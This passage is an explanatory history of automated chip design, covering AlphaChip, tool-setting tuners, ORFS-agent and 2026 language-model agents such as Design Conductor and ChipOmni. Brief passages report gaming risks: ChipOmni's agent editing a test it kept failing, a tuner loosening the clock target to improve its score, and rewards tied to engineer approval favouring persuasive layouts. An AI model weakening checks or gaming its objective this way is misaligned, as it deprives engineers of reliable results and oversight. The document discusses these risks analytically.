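| Hier-RTLMP | 5.30 | −165 | 28.9 | −150 |
| AlphaChip, pretrained | 5.00 | −88 | 33.2 | −230 |
| Language-model agent | 4.42 | −81 | 27.0 | −88 |

The commercial tools had the shortest total wirelength on both designs, but their worst slack was much poorer than that of the human layouts. Worst slack depends on a single path, so a placer can reduce total wirelength by shortening thousands of unimportant wires and still leave a critical one too long.

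The language-model agent had the best worst slack and the smallest total timing miss on both designs. Its lead over the human layout on Ariane is only 7 picoseconds, about half a percent of the clock period, and Ghose and colleagues report one result per method. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip nine times from scratch on a 7-nanometer version of Ariane, and the worst slack ranged from −97 to −198. Given that much variation, the agent and the human designer are about even. The gap between the agent and the commercial tools is larger and appears on both designs, so it is less likely to be luck.

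AlphaChip tied with the human layout on Ariane, which has 133 macros of equal size, but did much worse on BlackParrot, which has 220 macros of six sizes. So the strongest competitor to the human layouts in the 2026 comparison was a general model following written advice. Related agents now run substantial parts of the design flow.

### What AlphaChip can change

AlphaChip searches over macro positions on a grid, usually about 30 squares on each side. Like an annealing placer, it cannot delete a net or loosen a timing limit. During training it also searches over the weights of its networks, but the weights affect the chip only through the positions it chooses.

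People chose the three terms of the reward, their weights, the density limit and the order in which the program places the macros. Mirhoseini and colleagues considered letting the program learn this order, but rejected the idea because it would have made the search much harder.

While running, AlphaChip updates its networks and outputs positions for circuit blocks. Separate code calculates the reward, and the program cannot alter that code. Its layouts affect the world only after engineers accept them and a factory makes the chips, which are used to train other AI systems.

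The biggest difference between AlphaChip and earlier placers is that pretraining carries experience from one block to the next. More experience makes the program faster and better at choosing positions, but it has not given the program new kinds of action. After pretraining on 20 blocks, AlphaChip still places one macro per step on the same kind of grid.

Several later steps can reject a layout. A commercial tool places the small cells and measures timing and congestion, engineers compare the result with other layouts, and signoff checks the finished block. These steps matter more for AlphaChip than for a program with a reliable objective, because AlphaChip's reward does not include timing.

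### Why this agent is still a tool

AlphaChip is an agent by Sutton and Barto's definition. It is also a tool in Karnofsky's sense because, given a netlist, it calculates which layout should maximize a score and outputs that layout for others to use.

The two descriptions are compatible because the "actions" are parts of an answer. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that the underlying task is a contextual bandit problem, in which a program is given a situation, makes one choice and gets one score. They split the choice into steps because this made it easier to rule out overlapping macros. A version of AlphaChip that output all the positions at once would affect the world in the same way. Unlike a robot, which changes the world with each step, AlphaChip changes only a list in memory when it places a macro, and the program can discard that list.

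Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data, whereas AlphaChip generates its own examples by trying out layouts. But AlphaChip scores them with a calculation it already has, so it learns only what the netlist and the scoring code already contain about the outside world. A program that ordered test chips from a factory to improve its predictions would be gathering new information about the world.

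AlphaChip does have more foresight than annealing, which judges each swap by its immediate effect. AlphaChip's network places the first macro in a way that, during training, tended to produce a good score hundreds of steps later, and a companion network predicts the final score of an unfinished layout. This is learned anticipation, and assuming that the program "wants" a high score does help to predict where it will put things. (Whether a trained network might also contain a search of its own is a separate question.)

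By the test of Kenton and colleagues, whether AlphaChip is an agent depends on how engineers use it. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network would produce the same layout even if someone had reversed the meaning of the score. With fine-tuning, it would adapt to the reversed score within hours and learn to make wires long, but it could still respond to an obstacle only by moving macros.

The reward also creates no incentive to influence people. The score is computed before any engineer sees the layout, so training cannot favor layouts for being persuasive. If Google instead rewarded the program each time engineers accepted a layout, training would favor whatever won their approval, including features that looked good but did not help the chip. The program would still output only positions, but its score would depend on human reactions, much as the evolved radio's score depended on the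 computers in the room. A reward learned from experts' finished layouts carries less of this risk, because those layouts do not change in response to what the program does.

Google's TPU engineers were reluctant to use AlphaChip's layouts, and the researchers had to persuade them. Goldie and colleagues recall that this took a long time, even after the layouts began to measure better than human ones, and they consider the engineers' caution reasonable.

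## Programs that tune the design tools

AlphaChip took over one job that experts still did by hand. Another such job was running the design tools. A layout or synthesis program can have hundreds of settings, such as how densely to pack the cells or how hard to work on late signals. An engineer chose values, started a run that could take hours, read the reports, then changed a few settings and started again.

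Kahng's *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* lists choosing tool options among the things people were good at, along with predicting which designs would fail later in the flow. Ziegler, Reddy and Franch's *Design Flow Parameter Optimization with Multi-Phase Positive Nondeterministic Tuning* describes skilled IBM designers whose task was to get better power, performance and area than the tools delivered on their own. They could try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings, since 20 on-off settings already give over a million. Jung, Kahng and colleagues called the study of settings across the whole flow "largely ad hoc."

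### Why small changes give erratic results

Small changes to a design tool's settings can cause large changes in the result. Jeong and Kahng found this in commercial tools in *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation* (2010). When they changed timing requirements by 1 to 3 picoseconds, which makes a design no harder in practice, the worst slack after synthesis moved by up to 53 picoseconds. Layout was more erratic. In one processor block with a clock period of 1,200 picoseconds, the worst slack ranged from −96 to −287 picoseconds after tiny changes. In an encryption circuit, raising the density target by 1% changed the cell area by up to 16.4%.

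Good results at one stage did not reliably lead to good results at the next. Jeong and Kahng synthesized the encryption circuit with eight clock targets, then laid out each resulting netlist for the same 2-nanosecond clock. The netlist with the worst timing after synthesis had the best timing at signoff.

Ten years later, Chan, Kahng and Woo repeated such tests on two newer commercial layout tools in *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction* (2020). Some of the changes they tested had nothing to do with the circuit.

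| Change | Effect on wirelength |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the lines of the netlist file | A spread of up to 7% in one tool and 2.5% in the other |
| Renaming the cells or nets | None in one tool, up to 2.5% in the other |
| Moving a small keep-out area by 6 to 18 micrometers | From 3% less wire to 11.5% more |

One of the tools also gave different results when they reran it with identical settings.

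Placement and routing are too hard to solve exactly, so a commercial tool chains many approximate searches. When two moves look equally good, something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, may decide between them. A different choice gives the next search a different starting point, and the difference can grow from stage to stage. The tools also rely on quick timing estimates, which in Jeong and Kahng's tests could differ from signoff by more than 200 picoseconds.

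Engineers can exploit this noise by running the flow several times with tiny changes and keeping the best result, as Jeong and Kahng recommend. If each run has a 10% chance of producing an excellent layout, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one. In a comment under EEJournal's *Using Machine Learning to Optimize FPGA Layout and Timing*, an engineer describes changing a "useless parameter," the required frequency, in steps of 0.1 MHz until the design met its target.

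Noise also makes it hard to learn which settings are good. If an engineer runs two settings once each and one gives 2% less wire, the difference may be luck. The engineer can still use the lucky layout, but the same setting may not help on the next chip.

### Automatic tuners

Some of the first commercial tuners were for FPGAs, the rewirable chips that Thompson used. Plunify, founded in 2009, sells a program called InTime that runs on top of the chip vendors' own tools. It reads the RTL without changing it and uses machine learning to choose the tools' settings. According to EEJournal, InTime made some designs more than 50% faster and rescued 95% of projects with severe layout failures. The article gives no test data for either figure, so they are best treated as the company's claims.

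IBM automated the same loop for its own chips. The patent application *Synthesis Tuning System for VLSI Design Optimization* (Gristede and Ziegler, 2017) describes a program that selects a set of promising settings, runs the synthesis jobs in parallel, and analyzes the results together with those of earlier rounds.

The large EDA companies followed with general products. *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained* (Tabet, 2026) dates the first use of Synopsys's DSO.ai to 2018 and describes it as tuning flows and tool settings for several PPA goals at once. Cadence sells a competing product, Cerebrus. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) cites both as examples of Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing trials when each one takes a lot of time or computation.

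Tabet, who works for Synopsys, writes that AI had a dramatic effect on what chip designers could achieve, but offers no measurements. Kahng (2026) tells students in *Intro, Logistics, and OpenROAD* that the licenses of commercial tools forbid benchmarking, so outsiders cannot easily make their own. Vendors' productivity figures for these products therefore have little independent confirmation.

### One round of tuning

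Suppose an engineer lets a tuner change three settings: how densely to pack the cells, what share of the late paths to repair, and how many flip-flops to group on each branch of the clock wiring. The engineer also defines a PPA score. Each measure is relative to its value under the default settings, and lower is better:

score = 0.4 × power + 0.4 × clock period + 0.2 × area

The tuner begins with five runs, whose results here are made up.

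| Run | Density | Paths repaired | Group size | Power | Clock period | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 60% | 50% | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 70% | 100% | 20 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.956 |
| 4 | 60% | 100% | 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 85% | 100% | 30 | – | – | – | Routing failed |

From these results, the tuner fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried combination and how uncertain the prediction is. Predictions are more certain close to combinations it has already tried. It then calculates each candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero:

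expected improvement = (b − m) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (b − m) / s

Here b is the best score so far, m is the predicted score and s is the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Candidate | Density | Paths repaired | Group size | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
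| A | 71% | 100% | 20 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| B | 70% | 100% | 30 | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| C | 78% | 75% | 35 | 0.965 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

Candidate A is nearly the same as run 3, so running it would gain little. Candidate C has a worse predicted score than run 3 but the highest expected improvement, because the prediction is so uncertain that C might turn out much better. With two machines free, the tuner runs B and C. If B scores 0.941 and C scores 0.990, B becomes the new best, the model predicts worse scores near C than it did before, and the next round begins.

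The tuner does not use the meanings of the settings, so it would make the same choices if someone relabeled the columns. As with AlphaChip's reward, changing the weights can change which run scores best. If only power counted, run 2 would be the best of the first five.

### Layout in 24 hours without people

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a more ambitious goal than better settings. Its *IDEA* program sought software that could turn a circuit description into a finished layout in under 24 hours with no human in the loop, even for users with no design expertise. Military projects lacked the large specialist teams of commercial chipmakers and had design cycles two to three times as long. The program included Cadence's *MAGESTIC* (2019), a project with NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, and *MAGICAL*, a project for analog circuits, which people still mostly laid out by hand.

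OpenROAD, led by Kahng, began in June 2018 with $17.2 million from DARPA. In its launch slides, OpenROAD (2022) promised "24 hours, no humans – no PPA loss," for work that took a team at the University of Michigan more than ten weeks. The project planned to cut each design into small pieces, search on many computers in parallel, and use machine learning to predict what each tool would do. The tools would have to tune themselves. The slides also list as a technical challenge that humans "are in the loop for good reasons!"

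The project met its targets for time and human effort. *Leveling Up* (Kahng, 2022) reports that OpenROAD could produce a layout that satisfied the design rules within 24 hours and without human help, and that people had used it for over 180 tape-outs. According to OpenROAD's documentation, there have been more than 600 tape-outs in two older processes, at 130 and 180 nanometers.

Its tuner, AutoTuner, found better settings than the project's own expert users. In one of Kahng's examples, a small processor called Ibex had about a billion possible combinations of settings. Limited to 500 trials, AutoTuner cut wirelength by 16%, the clock period by 23% and power by 45% compared with the default settings. An engineer would also have improved on those defaults.

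It is less clear that OpenROAD met the promise of no PPA loss. UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success* says "the researchers did it," but its description of the challenge omits the PPA condition. Kahng's 2022 paper had described equal quality as something to be reached "eventually." By spring 2026, people were using OpenROAD for complete layouts only down to 12 nanometers, and for estimates in newer processes. Ghose and colleagues chose not to compare it directly with commercial tools because of differences in maturity and resources.

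### A language model as the tuner

ORFS-agent, which Ghose and colleagues built, puts a general language model in charge of tuning OpenROAD's flow. It adjusts up to 12 settings, including the clock target. A typical round has six steps:

1. The surrounding software launches 25 runs of the flow with different settings and stops any that exceed a time limit.
2. It collects the measurements. If a run stopped before routing finished, it uses an earlier estimate of the wirelength.
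3. The language model calls statistical functions to see how the settings relate to the results.
4. The model decides how to generate new settings, for example by fitting a Bayesian model and requesting 200 candidates.
5. It calls another function to narrow these to 25, balancing predicted quality against variety.
6. The software writes the chosen values into the configuration files, and the next round begins.

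The language model therefore directs Bayesian optimization instead of replacing it. Ghose and colleagues compared the agent with AutoTuner on three circuits in two manufacturing processes. The table gives averages relative to the default settings, which are set to 1. Lower values are better.

| Tuner | Flow runs | Wirelength | Clock period | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTuner | 1,000 | 0.809 | 0.850 | 0.878 |
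| Agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 600 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Agent with Kimi K2.5 | 600 | 0.802 | 0.841 | 0.854 |

The oldest model did worse than AutoTuner on average, while the two newer ones did slightly better. Ghose and colleagues (2026) summarize this as equal quality in roughly 40% fewer iterations. But they set the number of iterations for both methods in advance, so the 40% does not measure how many AutoTuner needed to reach a given quality.

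In another of their tests, both tuners had 375 runs and four settings to adjust, and the agent had to propose values without Bayesian functions. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent's designs still used 0.9% to 1.5% less wire than AutoTuner's in all six cases.

Noise makes such small leads hard to interpret. Ghose and colleagues repeated the Kimi version 20 times on Ibex, and the final wirelength varied by about 5%. At least five of those runs had a longer final wirelength than AutoTuner's single result. The lead is more convincing across all six cases than in any one of them.

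The tuners differed more on measures outside their objective. When the only objective was wirelength, AutoTuner's score gave no weight to speed. It cut Ibex's wire by 17% in a 7-nanometer process, but the clock period rose from 1,361 to 3,244 picoseconds, so the chip would run at less than half its original speed. The agent with Sonnet 4.6 used slightly less wire and reached a clock period of 1,261 picoseconds. Ghose and colleagues suspect that the model avoided settings that hurt speed because it had access to the clock figures.

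Ghose and colleagues also warn that stronger models may optimize the stated target more aggressively and let other measures get worse. Their final results don't show this for clock speed. With wirelength as the only target and 12 settings to adjust, Sonnet 4.6 ended with a slightly shorter clock period than Sonnet 3.5 in every case. They still advise engineers to tell the agent how much each of the other measures may worsen, which they can do in an ordinary sentence.

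In some experiments the agent could also search the web. This helped slightly at 200 runs and hurt slightly at 600. Some searches turned up the paper that describes ORFS-agent.

### What a tuner can change

| Question | AutoTuner | ORFS-agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does it search over? | Values of the flow's settings | The same, plus ways of analyzing the results |
| Who sets the objective? | An engineer, as a formula | An engineer, in words and formulas |
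| What can it change while running? | Settings files and which jobs run | The same, with web searches if allowed |
| What does it carry over? | Results within a tuning job, and optionally the best settings from earlier ones | Results and short summaries within a job |
| What can reject its output? | The router, timing analysis, signoff and engineers | The same |

A tuner has to launch other programs to test its candidates, whereas a placer tests them in its own memory. Choosing the next trial is the small control problem that Demski noticed inside selection. Tuners can also learn across projects, though so far in limited ways. AutoTuner can start from settings that worked before. ORFS-agent has general knowledge from its language model's training, but Ghose and colleagues say that current agents don't accumulate experience over weeks or months as a researcher does.

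These abilities bring tuners closer to agents. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a tuner starts the runs it chooses. If someone reversed the effect of the density setting, a tuner would adapt within a few rounds, but a placer would not. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this adaptation counts in favor of calling the tuner an agent. But a tuner responds to obstacles only by trying other values, and its runs produce only files that engineers can discard.

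Some of those values still need watching. The clock target, for example, is both a setting and a design requirement. If a tuner is allowed to loosen it, the tuner can improve a poorly designed score by making the chip slower. Signoff against the loosened target would not catch this, so someone has to check the result against the original requirement.

The software around the language model keeps ORFS-agent within the flow. Sonnet 4.6 can write programs, but in each round the software accepts only 25 sets of values for the listed settings, in a fixed format. Agents that write the design itself are not limited to such a narrow format.

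## Language-model agents that run the whole design flow

A tuner such as ORFS-agent changes a few settings but not the circuit. In 2026 several groups built language-model agents that do much more of the design work. These agents write the RTL and its tests, run the synthesis and layout tools, read the reports and then revise the RTL. An engineer describes the chip at the start and may not step in again until there is a layout.

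### A processor from 219 words

One of the first such agents was Design Conductor, from the company Verkor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word document into the layout of a small processor, VerCore.

The document specified a processor that runs the basic 32-bit instructions of RISC-V, an open standard, plus multiplication. It needed a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It also had to average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction (CPI). The target clock rate was 1.6 GHz, and the score on CoreMark, a common speed test, was to be as high as possible. The agent could use OpenROAD for the layout and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

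Design Conductor consists of many language-model sessions that share a memory. They mostly need only three tools, which run commands, edit files and start further sessions. The agent can change the order of work, but a typical project goes like this:

1. The agent writes a proposal that describes each pipeline stage and how data passes between stages.
2. Another session reviews the proposal by following instructions through it cycle by cycle. For the multiplier, the review covered seven situations and raised two major concerns.
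3. The agent writes the RTL for each module together with a test, and corrects the module until it passes.
4. It joins the modules, runs whole programs on the simulated processor and compares every step with Spike.
5. It runs synthesis and layout, reads the timing reports and revises the RTL, and sometimes the proposal too.

In one test, the processor's third stored value differed from Spike's. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table and traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but ran it anyway.

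The agent made larger changes in response to the timing reports. A processor that decides early whether to jump wastes one cycle on each jump instead of two, but it has to fit more logic into a single cycle, which can lower the clock rate. The agent took versions of both kinds through layout, and the fastest was one that wasted one cycle per jump.

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the requested clock speed. Krishna and colleagues compare its CoreMark score to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Verkor stopped the agent after it had used a certain number of tokens, the units of text that language models process, rather than letting it decide when to finish.

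### The missing requirement

When the document did not include the CPI limit, the agent sometimes built a much worse processor, which handled jumps poorly and was slow to pass results from one instruction to the next. When the limit was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its test and made sure the processor met the limit.

The number of instructions a processor completes per second is its clock rate divided by its CPI. At 1.48 GHz and a CPI of 1.5, that is about 990 million. A processor that reached the full 1.6 GHz with a CPI of 2 would complete only 800 million, although it would look better judged by clock rate alone.

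The request for a high CoreMark score should have ruled out such a design, since wasted cycles lower the score. The agent seems to have worked more reliably toward a fixed numerical threshold than toward the general goal of doing as well as possible. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the specification must be very precise and measurable.

They also found that the models sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were ordinary software. Once, the agent assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. Another time, it missed its timing target and began restructuring the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. The agent eventually used the timing reports to correct these mistakes, but this took extra time and tokens. According to Tom's Hardware, Verkor estimates that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten human experts to guide the system.

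A small RISC-V processor is also a fairly easy target. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes how one researcher reached a similar clock rate with publicly available Claude models on a single workstation. (GDS is the usual file format for layouts.) Four runs took just over two and a half hours in total and used $9.80 worth of tokens. Hsu's processor was simpler, with no multiplier and a two-cycle penalty for jumps, so a similar clock rate does not mean it was as fast as VerCore. But Verkor's elaborate system was not necessary to get from a written description to a working layout.

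Both projects used ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometer process, so no factory could make these layouts as they stand. The models may also have seen RISC-V processors in training, since many are freely available online. Verkor considers this objection "specious," but its next project was a better response to it than that dismissal.

### An 80-hour project

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that used models released in April 2026 to design hardware for TurboQuant, an algorithm that Google had announced only in March. TurboQuant compresses the working memory that a language model builds up as it reads and writes text. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it.

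The engineers supplied the TurboQuant papers, a software version and about a page of instructions. They set a clock target of 125 MHz and chose the type of FPGA, but left much of the structure open, including how the block should connect to the rest of the system. Over 80 hours, the agent wrote its own specification, designed a block with 5,129 arithmetic units and laid it out for the FPGA at the target speed. The tokens cost 12 times as much as they did for VerCore.

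Verification was harder than for VerCore because the agent used low-precision arithmetic where it could, so the design's results differed slightly from the software version's. The agent had to trace each difference to find out whether it came from a mistake or from acceptable rounding. One came from a fault in a unit that computes exponentials, and the agent replaced the formula with a more accurate one. Because simulation was slow, the full test used a text of only 64 tokens, though Krishna and colleagues would have liked to try about 32,000.

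The agent did very well on a smaller task. The engineers asked for a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers at 500 MHz, then switched to a different FPGA and raised the target to 800 MHz. The agent tried many combinations of tool settings and reached 896 MHz. Its circuit was faster than the FPGA maker's own version but used slightly more logic. The agent checked the circuit on 918,000 test cases.

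Some of the new problems came from the agent's larger role. It sometimes set overly ambitious goals, such as too high a clock rate. It also proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a tool script would have been enough. When someone asked a simple question, such as how many arithmetic units the design had, it could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving an answer it already had.

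Human review was the main bottleneck. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues have found is for designers to think through the power, speed and area limits before the agent starts.

### ChipOmni and the difficulty of writing tests

*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. One plans and carries out the design, a second runs outside tools to check it, a third diagnoses failures, and a fourth decides which information to keep for later. Wang and colleagues tested the system with several language models and compared it with the models alone or with earlier systems that used them.

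| Task | Model | Without ChipOmni | With ChipOmni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design an analog circuit (30 tasks) | GPT-5 | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| The same | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| The same | Qwen3.6-Reasoner | 75.5% | 87.1% |
| Write a test that accepts a correct circuit | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| Write a test that judges faulty circuits as a reference test does | GPT-4o | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Share of planted faults caught by written assertions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.2% | 18.3% |

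The first five rows show how often a single attempt succeeded. An assertion (last row) is a statement that should always be true of a circuit, such as "two units never write to the same place at once."

The agents were much better at designing circuits than at writing checks for them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, which explains part of the gap, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in both sets of results. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, an agent that designs a chip on its own has to do both, and a weak check can let a faulty design through.

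*ChipOmni* also describes a complete project, in which the system designed a minimal processor from a written specification, extended it to a five-stage pipeline, and added memory and connections to other devices. The layout has 224,181 cells, not counting filler, and passed signoff without human help after the start. The 25 MHz clock target was easy to meet, since the slowest path had almost 24 of the 40 nanoseconds to spare. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

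The older tools did much of the optimization. The first detailed routing broke the factory's design rules in 82,385 places, and OpenROAD's router removed all these violations in seven passes. The language model chose settings that gave the router a solvable problem.

It also worked through 12 recorded problems over 16 sessions. When the tests of the chip's general-purpose pins kept failing, it changed the startup program, the pipeline, the processor's interface and the test itself. Changing the test may have been a proper repair, since tests can be wrong, but an agent that can change a test can also weaken it. Wang and colleagues have not yet systematically evaluated limits on what the system may change, or ways of auditing its actions.

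### Running commercial tools

Most of these projects used open-source tools, whose manuals and code are public. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on commercial tools in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*. The agents received the finished RTL of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, and had to take it through synthesis, layout and a round of late corrections. Deng and colleagues compared three agent architectures and four language models under two timing targets, and scored the final design and the number of stages each agent completed.

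Written instructions for each tool helped the agents understand individual steps but did not make them reliable at completing the whole flow. Many of the layout failures occurred because the agents issued commands that did not suit the installed version of a tool or the mode it was running in, which had little to do with chip design. Agents that got about equally far also differed by a factor of up to 141 on a measure of design quality relative to time and cost.

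*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 11 models on 353 layout tasks and found that they did much better on the concepts than on operating the tools. A placement program can produce a poor layout, but it doesn't fail in this way because its job doesn't include working out how to run the software.

Results on small coding problems can therefore overstate a language model's design ability. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) compares relying on them to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes.

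### Rebuilding a circuit from its pins

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replicate a working circuit in a simulator when they can only set its input pins and read its outputs. The agent has six hours to work out what the circuit does and submit a netlist that behaves identically. The 18 circuits include processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. In half of the trials, the agent also receives a short description of the circuit's purpose and pins.

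Hidden tests compare the submission with the original cycle by cycle. The score is:

score = 0.5 × F + 0.5 × S

F is the share of tests passed, with longer tests counting for more. S measures efficiency and counts only if the netlist passes every test. It is the product of three ratios, which are the original's power, area and delay, each divided by the submission's. For example, a netlist that passes every test with 1.52 times the power, 1.22 times the area and the same delay has an S of 0.54 and a score of 0.77, compared with a score of 1 for the original.

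Each model had 36 trials with a description and 36 without.

| Model | Fully correct, no description | Fully correct, with description | Mean score over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 14 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

Across all six models, agents produced a fully correct circuit in 12.0% of trials without a description and 14.8% of trials with one. For eight of the 18 circuits, no agent produced a fully correct version. The two leading models succeeded in 39% of their trials, so the averages are low mostly because of the other four.

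Agents typically failed by choosing the wrong experiments. They tended to confirm that their circuit handled ordinary inputs and rarely tried the unusual ones that would have exposed a wrong theory, such as an interruption halfway through a transfer. Sixteen submissions scored above 99% on F but still failed at least one test. In one trial with a network circuit, the agent ran 26 of its own comparisons and found no difference. The hidden tests then revealed that, in some situations, its circuit never sent a required signal.

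The same behavior would be a problem in an agent that tests its own chip. Gou and colleagues could catch these errors because they had the original circuit and had hidden the tests, but a team with a new design has no original to compare against.

The agents were also weak optimizers by the standards of synthesis tools. Only three of the 58 correct circuits had a better combination of power, area and delay than its original, which the benchmark's developers had carefully optimized. Two of the three were GPT-6-Astra's versions of a circuit for running AI models, and both scored more than twice as well as the original on this combined measure. The originals come from public projects, so the agents may have remembered some of them.

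### Making an existing processor faster

Agents have done better when they had more time and reliable measurements. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) started from BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers at Berkeley had developed for over a decade. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents studied detailed performance data, proposed changes, wrote the RTL and combined the best versions. After less than a month, the processor completed 85% more instructions per cycle and ran at a 27% higher clock rate. It finished a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original, but took up 33% more area.

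The loop ran without human involvement, but designing it took many months. In the first version, agents worked on whatever slowed the processor most. This bottleneck hardly changed between rounds, so the agents neglected everything else. Cui and colleagues then assigned the agents different parts of the processor in turn. When instructions per cycle stopped improving, the researchers changed the objective to running time, which also rewards a faster clock. They ran the evaluation in a separate environment that the agents could neither read nor alter.

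This is the clearest case of language-model agents greatly improving on an expert design. Many of the ideas may have come from published processor research, some of which the agents could read in the first version, but the agents still had to make those ideas work together in one processor.

### What the EDA companies sell as autonomous

All three large EDA companies now sell agents or are about to. Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) describes a product that combines Cadence's existing design tools with language models from Nvidia. The agent runs inside OpenShell, Nvidia software meant to keep it secure.

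Synopsys followed in September with Autopilot. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialized agents that work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Synopsys planned to make Autopilot generally available by the end of the year. Siemens advertises "Verification and Fixes While Engineers Sleep," according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*.

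Downing (2026) points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these companies use "autonomous" in different ways. Cadence's phrase suggests an extra team member, while Synopsys's suggests a group of specialists that a customer can combine with others. Siemens's slogan describes work that continues overnight, presumably for engineers to look at in the morning. An agent could fit any of these descriptions and still have no say in the chip's purpose, its clock rate or when it goes to the factory.

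Downing also notes that the new agents "all answer to older tools." A language model still has to run synthesis, layout and timing analysis to find out whether a design is fast enough, and these programs work much as they did when engineers ran them. The non-agentic optimizers of earlier decades therefore still do most of the numerical optimization, and the agent decides what they optimize.

### Agents that rewrite the design tools

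Ghose and colleagues sort the agents into three tiers according to what they change. Tier 1 agents run existing tools and adjust their settings, as ORFS-agent does. Tier 2 agents edit the tools' source code. Tier 3 agents use the tools to produce part of a design, such as the macro layouts that nearly matched human ones. The tiers are not levels of autonomy, and one project can span several. Design Conductor, for example, does both Tier 1 and Tier 3 work.

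Tier 2 is new in this history. In one of the group's projects, language models improved OpenROAD's placement program through an evolutionary search. An agent proposes a change to the code, such as a different constant, a new rule or a rewritten algorithm. The surrounding software compiles the new version, runs it on test circuits and reports the wirelength and details such as how far cells had to move to reach legal positions. The search then builds on the versions that do well. The evolved placers produced layouts with less wire than the standard version on several circuits and manufacturing processes, and the advantage remained after routing.

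A second project let agents change code anywhere in OpenROAD. This is harder because a change to the part that resizes gates can affect placement, which affects routing. Before editing, the agent must write a plan that states its hypothesis, the files it will change and the result it expects. The new code must compile, pass the existing tests and produce layouts that meet the design rules. For some changes, the agent must also supply a mathematical property of the code that a proof checker can confirm, since a faster program may still contain a hidden error. The accepted changes reduced wirelength, clock period and power.

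An agent that edits the placer can add new kinds of moves to it, something only programmers could do before. The new placer still outputs only positions, so it is no more agentic than the old one. But the change stays in the tool and affects every later chip engineers design with it, including chips the agent never tested.

No current agent does an engineer's whole research job, from reading about an idea to building it into the tools and judging whether it helps. Ghose and colleagues think the main obstacles now lie less in the language models than in the systems around them, such as memory and trustworthy evaluation.

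### How these agents differ from every earlier case

Earlier programs searched over answers of a fixed form, such as lists of coordinates, netlists or values for 12 settings. Of these programs, the clock-gating agents had the most freedom because they could rewrite RTL, but they could not change the check. Design Conductor can write any file and run any command that its computer permits, so its search can include the tests, the scripts that run the tools and, in version 2.0, the specification.

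People still set the overall objective, and the CPI example shows that the result depends heavily on how they word it. But the agent now fills in what they leave out. A router that raises the penalty for crowded regions follows a rule that a programmer wrote, but no one gave Design Conductor a rule for choosing the clock targets that turned out too high.

While running, the agents change files and start other programs, as a tuner does, but with far fewer restrictions. Hsu's agent installed its own tools. For one project, Verkor's engineers asked Design Conductor to report its progress in a Slack channel, so it also messaged people as it worked, which no earlier program in this history did.

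Design Conductor manages its own memories, which last indefinitely, though Verkor keeps each customer's memories separate. AlphaChip also carried experience from one block to the next, but that experience could only affect where it placed macros, whereas Design Conductor's written notes can affect anything it does later, from how it tests a multiplier to how it interprets a request.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, these systems are much better candidates for agents than earlier programs. When the engineers changed the timing target partway through the TurboQuant project, Design Conductor restructured large parts of the design to meet it. When a test fails, it looks for the cause and tries another approach, without needing a list of alternatives in advance. Assuming that it is trying to satisfy the specification helps predict its next step. This does not show that it wants anything beyond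 the task. Verkor's engineers ended the VerCore run when they chose to, and their account mentions no difficulty.

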